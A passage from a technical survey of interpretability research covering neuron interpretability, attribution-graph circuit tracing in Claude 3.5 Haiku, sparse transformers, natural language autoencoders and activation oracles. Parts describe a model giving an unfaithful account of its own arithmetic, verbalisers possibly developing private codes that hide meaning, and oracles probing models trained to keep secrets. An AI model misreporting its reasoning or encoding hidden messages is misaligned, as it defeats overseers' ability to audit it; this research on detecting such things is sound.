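*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He has also reinterpreted an older finding from 2019, when he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition and thought later neurons could reconstruct the car feature. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons,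 and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars of many kinds, instead of combining unrelated things. This is probably his best evidence, because under superposition a network short of neurons should mix unrelated concepts. But it comes from an image model, and language models may have many more concepts to represent.

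To explain the neurons that still look mixed, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one pattern during training, then related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily conclude that it combined two unrelated patterns.

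This explanation makes the estimates hard to pin down, because almost any two things are related if one looks for long enough. Cammarata says his own figures for the share of neurons with one job depend on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. They also depend on how weak an activation the researcher counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, but his samples were small. He advises against reading much into a single score, and kept one only because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

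In 2022 Anthropic built models with a different nonlinear function, SoLU, which raised the share of neurons interpretable at first glance from 35% to 60%. But the researchers later came to think superposition might continue in the smaller activations, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

Other researchers were unconvinced by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

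### Tests on language models

In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When the team deleted the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in every forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore seem to matter little on average, which supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong ones.

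The team then traced what activated each neuron and how later parts of the model used its output, and grouped the neuron's roles into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles.

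AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested these in several ways. Given only a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the team deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with guesses based on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from the deletion that such guesses could have repaired. A good description therefore captures much of what a neuron does when it is strongly active.

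The sparsity result depends on the model and on the way of counting. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also excluded from its deletions one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%.

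Averages over ordinary text may also miss the behaviour that matters most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability researchers set out to explain unexpected and harmful behaviour, including on unfamiliar inputs. A neuron's rare mode or weak activation could matter in those cases, even if deleting it hardly affects the model's predictions on average.

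Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) uses the J-lens to read what a neuron adds to the residual stream, instead of looking only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity, but it adds the word "John" in both contexts.

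In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower finding than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions. The way a neuron is described also matters. Saying that the John neuron "adds the name John" is accurate, but it doesn't specify which John the name refers to.

Shone and Dunlap address two other reasons for giving up on neurons. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, although researchers had thought that the layers didn't share a common code, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. They also confirmed earlier findings that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

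*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen for their meaning steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which also beat the autoencoders on this kind of task.

### Labelled parts and the procedure

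If neurons prove to be good units of analysis, inspecting a model becomes simpler. Researchers wouldn't need to train a second network or account for what it failed to reconstruct, and two teams studying the same model would be discussing the same parts. Tracing how the parts affect one another should also become easier. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that an SAE feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing how one feature leads to another can produce an unmanageably large circuit.

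But labels alone don't explain how a model reached an answer. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 uses for a single token. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components and now focuses on work that could help with safety sooner.

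Anthropic (2025) described its approach as finding the features first and then working out the circuits through which they interact. Its researchers draw these circuits as attribution graphs. The dispute over neurons is mostly about which parts to put in such a graph. Even reliable labels for "Peru", "currency" and "sol" wouldn't show which route the model took in the Lima run.

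## Tracing the procedure that produced an answer

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out a step of its computation. To find one, researchers work out which parts were active and how each affected the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on doing this for single prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

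One of their prompts closely resembles the Lima one. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas, or it could use a memorised link between the two cities. The trace showed both routes, with one chain of features running from Dallas to Texas to Austin and other connections going directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento", so the route through the state mattered even though a shortcut existed. Shortcuts can also matter a lot. In work that Pan and colleagues review, performance on multi-step questions fell by a factor of nearly three once researchers removed the shortcuts.

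### Building an attribution graph

Such a trace produces a diagram called an attribution graph. Most of its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to the next.

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with parts that are easier to read. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation at one point in the network, which doesn't show how the model got from one activation to the next. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

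$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell h^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $h^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ holds the feature strengths and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

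The replacement is fairly rough, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% on Haiku. In a smaller 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLPs at once preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts, though the team had excluded easy prompts on which the original model was very confident.

For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which correct the transcoder's errors. They also freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes correct errors of any size, so this match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Error nodes have no labels or incoming arrows, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there.

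With attention and rescaling frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and the researchers can calculate each arrow separately:

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The source feature's strength is $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the direct effect of each unit of that strength on the target feature's input. For example, if a Dallas feature has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a Texas feature, the arrow between them has a value of 2. The values of all the arrows into the Texas feature add up to its total input.

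Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph. The team rescales the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to one, puts them in a matrix $A$, and adds up the paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The $A^2$ term covers paths with two arrows, $A^3$ covers paths with three, and so on. The researchers then remove the nodes with the least total influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

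Researchers then group similar features by hand. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagrams in the two papers therefore depend on human judgement.

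The last step is to test the graph on the original model, which may work differently from its replacement. Lindsey and colleagues usually push a group of features to the opposite of its normal value and see what changes. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals instead. They chose the labels and groups before running these tests, but their technique holds some activations fixed, so part of the internal effect was bound to match the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

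### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is unusually well suited to tracing because researchers can check every case. The team ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active at the equals sign. They used the plots to correct some feature labels. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on examples of ordinary text, but the plots showed that it was for adding 6 and 9.

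On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit in parallel:

| Path | Inputs | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A number near 36 and one near 60 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Sum near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Sum ends in 5 |

The estimate near 92 and the last digit of 5 jointly activate features for a sum ending in 95, and the model answers 95. These leave little doubt about the answer, because 95 is three away from 92, while the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is seven away. This method doesn't need carrying, because the size path works with the full numbers and its estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

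It might seem simpler for one feature to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, but a single feature can't do this. Its input is some amount $u$ for the first number plus some amount $v$ for the second, so

$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

To detect sums of 5, the feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above it too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Haiku gets around this with what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, which are active for particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Like many people, Haiku has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers.

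Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disabled the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the team warns against reading too much into the exact numbers.

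Haiku also uses the same parts outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. That volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the team swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the procedure is general.

### The model's explanation of its sum

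After Haiku answered 95, the team asked how it got there. Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The team also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Haiku's explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't describe the procedure that produced the answer.

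Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests this is because Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Those didn't teach it how to add within a forward pass, so it developed its own method during training.

The example shows that a model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with the calculation it describes. One reply can't show whether Haiku lacked access to its own method or just gave the usual answer to a familiar question. The graph is also incomplete, so some carrying could have happened in the parts it leaves out, although the suppression tests show that the answer depended heavily on the two paths.

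The example also doesn't show that written steps are generally unfaithful, because Haiku explained itself after answering, when its words could no longer affect the result. If it had written the carrying steps first, later forward passes could have used the 15 and the carried 1 from the text, and the same explanation might have been accurate.

### Helices and heuristics

Other researchers have described addition in language models quite differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activation for a number $a$ is approximately a fixed matrix times this list:

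$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every $T$ numbers. Together, the first entry and the pairs form a kind of helix.

A model can add two numbers by adding the angles that represent them. With $T = 10$, a full turn covers 10 numbers, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The total is 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position for 5. With $T = 100$, a full turn covers 100 numbers, and the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. Their total of 342° is the position for 95. The $T = 10$ angle is still useful because it separates neighbouring numbers by 36°, compared with only 3.6° for $T = 100$. A small error could therefore blur the $T = 100$ reading by a few units and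 still leave the last digit clear from the $T = 10$ reading.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching the fitted helix into the model in place of the real activation for the first number. By their measure, the helix raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, and the real activation raised it by 8.34. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, but they suspect that the model uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$.

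Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each follow simple rules. When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158. Other neurons following different rules also raise that score, and 158 gets the highest total. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for the model to solve arithmetic problems correctly, and the team matched 91% of the most important neurons to some type of rule.

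These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. They share two models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the helix mostly describes how a model represents numbers, while the heuristics describe what neurons do with them. A neuron that reads a circular code will respond to numbers at regular intervals, so it can look like a rule for numbers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found features similar to Nikankin's in Haiku, and think their own rough and precise paths are essentially what the clock method does. They also add the connections between the rules, turning the bag of heuristics into a "graph of heuristics".

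Some differences remain, such as Haiku's features for answers that start with certain digits, which the helix doesn't describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once, and that models which split numbers into separate digits must need extra steps. Whether all this counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right and Llama 3.1 got 98.0%, but their errors don't settle the question, because either an imprecise clock or an incomplete set of rules could cause them.

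### What the graphs leave out

Addition was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced reader can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, and testing that picture can take longer. Each graph explains one output token, so reading the graphs for a 1,000-token chain of thought, at two hours each, would take about a year of full-time work.

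When tracing works, it can reveal a procedure nobody was looking for. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet. The team had expected it to write the line word by word and find a rhyme at the end. When the team added "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word at the same point in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

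The method's most serious gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It freezes the attention weights, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, when Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. In July 2025 Anthropic published an extension that explains attention through pairs of interacting features.

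Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to trace. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace why Haiku refused. Safety investigators often care about unusual inputs like this one.

Features that stay inactive can matter too, but they don't appear in a graph by default. Haiku tends to say it can't answer a question unless something suppresses that response, such as a famous name like Michael Jordan. An invented name like Michael Batkin doesn't suppress it. To explain why Haiku made something up, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

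Finally, a graph for one prompt doesn't explain how the model handles other prompts. The replacement model has connections that are the same for every prompt, but many link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Most connections made sense when the team considered only features involved in addition, but elsewhere they were usually hard to interpret. A convincing graph also doesn't rule out a different circuit that fits equally well.

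### Models with fewer connections

OpenAI has tried training models to have small circuits from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as they could, by fixing each at its average value, while keeping the model's performance at a set level. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

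One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive for any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
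3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last position, where the model predicts the matching one.

This account explains why the attention head looks where it does, which Anthropic's original graphs could not.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checks whether the result is above a threshold. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar error is much stronger evidence that the team understood the circuit than explaining a correct answer afterwards.

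Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar capability, for both training and use. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The three circuits they examined by hand, chosen because they looked simple, each took a researcher about a day. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

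The researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

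### Automating the work

Software can now produce the graphs for many open models, but interpreting them is harder to automate. In 2025, Anthropic released a library for generating the graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits.

Some 2026 work aims to make the parts simpler or reduce the computation needed to find them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is about extracting circuits more efficiently. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of simple basic parts holds automation back.

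AI models can already write many of the labels, as they did in Goodfire's study of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels for their 2025 graphs, but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

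## Having a model describe internal activity in words

A label describes a single feature or neuron, and someone still has to fit hundreds of labels together. It would be quicker to have a second language model describe a whole activation. Anthropic published a method for doing this in May 2026, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA turns an activation into something readable and then rebuilds the activation from it, but it produces a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of features.

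### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, writes descriptions of activations. Its prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector and contains a placeholder token where the vector belongs. Before the verbaliser answers, the software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation multiplied by a fixed factor.

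The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description. It has no layers beyond the one the original activation came from. A learned linear map converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

For the Lima prompt, the verbaliser might receive the activation at the final "the" and write "question about Peru's currency, 'sol' expected next". The reconstructor then has to work out from those words what the activation was. Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

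$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description that the verbaliser $V$ writes, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because it samples its words at random. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty limits how far its writing style drifts from where it started.

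Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

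An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start", in which they cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training begins. Claude is given only the text, so the verbaliser first learns to imitate another model's guesses about what the activations contain.

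The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, for example using "Tuesday" to mean Peru. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To look for codes in the finished NLAs, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. As with chains of thought, though, paraphrasing can't detect every code. If a verbaliser consistently wrote "Bolivia" when the activation was about Peru, the reconstructor could learn to correct for it.

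The team also used descriptions to intervene on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Haiku, the NLA described the same plan to end the rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made Opus choose odd numbers more often.

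The second result is harder to dismiss, because the edit didn't mention the output it produced. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker interpretation. The difference between the two reconstructions contains the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalised. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that the NLA's description of it as a belief was correct.

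### Which claims to believe

The NLA's description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives this as an example of confabulation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the NLA's descriptions into separate claims and checked them against the passages. Claims about the theme of a passage were right 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about specific details 24%. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

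Two other patterns can help a reader judge which claims are true. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this can't settle whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings with independent methods.

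These checks cover only claims about the input text. Nobody can check the text to see whether the model "suspects a test" or "plans to rhyme with rabbit", and Anthropic uses NLAs in audits largely to find judgements like these that the model hasn't put into words. NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so auditors have to choose which tokens of a long transcript to examine.

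### Starting from false descriptions

Other researchers used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied the summaries in the warm start. In the first experiment, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add this sentence to every description. The sentence took up space without describing the activation, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the run.

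Next, the team had Claude add a love of Carthage to the summaries themselves. After 100 training steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. So training can remove a bias in the summaries if the bias doesn't help the reconstruction.

In the third experiment, the team told Claude to make every statement false. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. To compare this NLA with a normal one, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge descriptions of 1,000 new passages. They counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage, with partial credit.

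| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries explained nearly as much variance as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made it very slightly more truthful but made the normal NLA much less truthful. It was therefore impossible to tell from the final FVEs alone which NLA to trust.

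One explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when the rest of its description was false. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that Anthropic's NLAs for open models write three paragraphs, the last about the current token. When the replication team trained an NLA on the last paragraph alone, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

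The replication used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version. Its best NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, even though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61. An implausible claim may still be true of the model, which might have misread the passage.

Using a larger model alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B and 76% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times as large. When they trained their own NLAs on three open models, confabulation rose along with the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the trend may depend on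 the model or the training.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

The same descriptions can still be useful. In tests by Lek and colleagues, a judge model given only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of their examples suggests this is possible because a description can get the topic right even when its details are wrong. The passage says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name, and the NLA's description correctly concerns someone's real name but offers three invented ones.

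Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A cloakroom attendant can use a ticket to fetch the right coat even though the ticket doesn't describe the coat. Similarly, a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does. They compare this problem to unfaithful chains of thought.

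*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) changes one claim at a time to separate whether a claim is grounded from whether it is true of the text. A claim is "grounded" if reversing it makes the reconstruction worse, but a grounded claim can still be false. Even a claim that is both grounded and true may not describe how the model uses the activation later.

The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations of length 1, the smallest average error any reconstructor can achieve after reading a description $z$ is

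$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that the description might refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, as all four directions did, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward for it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now identifies the original as "right". On three models, this kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, so it can favour a false claim that helps the prediction.

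Rewarding truth directly can instead make the descriptions vague. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model throughout training to reward claims it could confirm and penalise those it could refute. For a passage about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities, while the one trained with the judge described a "likely university setting". Using the judge only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate without much of this vagueness.

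But the judge could compare claims only with the passage and its likely continuations. Its instructions were to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, the claims an investigator most needs to trust.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model gave an answer. They collected questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong when a hint pointed to the wrong option, and asked a judge to decide whether the hint had caused the mistake, based on the NLA's description. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the NLA clearly helped. They also cite work in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

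### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA chooses what to mention. An activation oracle instead answers a question such as "Is the sentiment positive?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained these models on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant was using
- yes-or-no questions about a text
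- requests to predict the words just before or after the activations

The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation. After an early layer, the software adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the models had secret instructions in coded form, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. Because the right answer is known, these tests are stronger evidence than a description that only sounds plausible. But the oracles often guessed wrong and weren't trained to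 express uncertainty.

A question can also lead the oracle towards an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can use the question to write a convincing reply without finding anything in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by up to 10%.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on LessWrong, reports that an oracle could barely predict whether a model was about to answer A or B, scoring 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. For arithmetic problems, it made up numbers. It did better at predicting neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought, where it was more accurate than a language model that saw only the same tokens. But on politically sensitive topics, it answered more readily when it received no activations, apparently because its training had made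 it more likely to reveal information it had already learned.

### Does the description add anything to the prompt?

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge. Given an activation from the Lima prompt, it could recover the word "Lima" and then work out the currency itself. Its answer would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the original model had identified the country as Peru.

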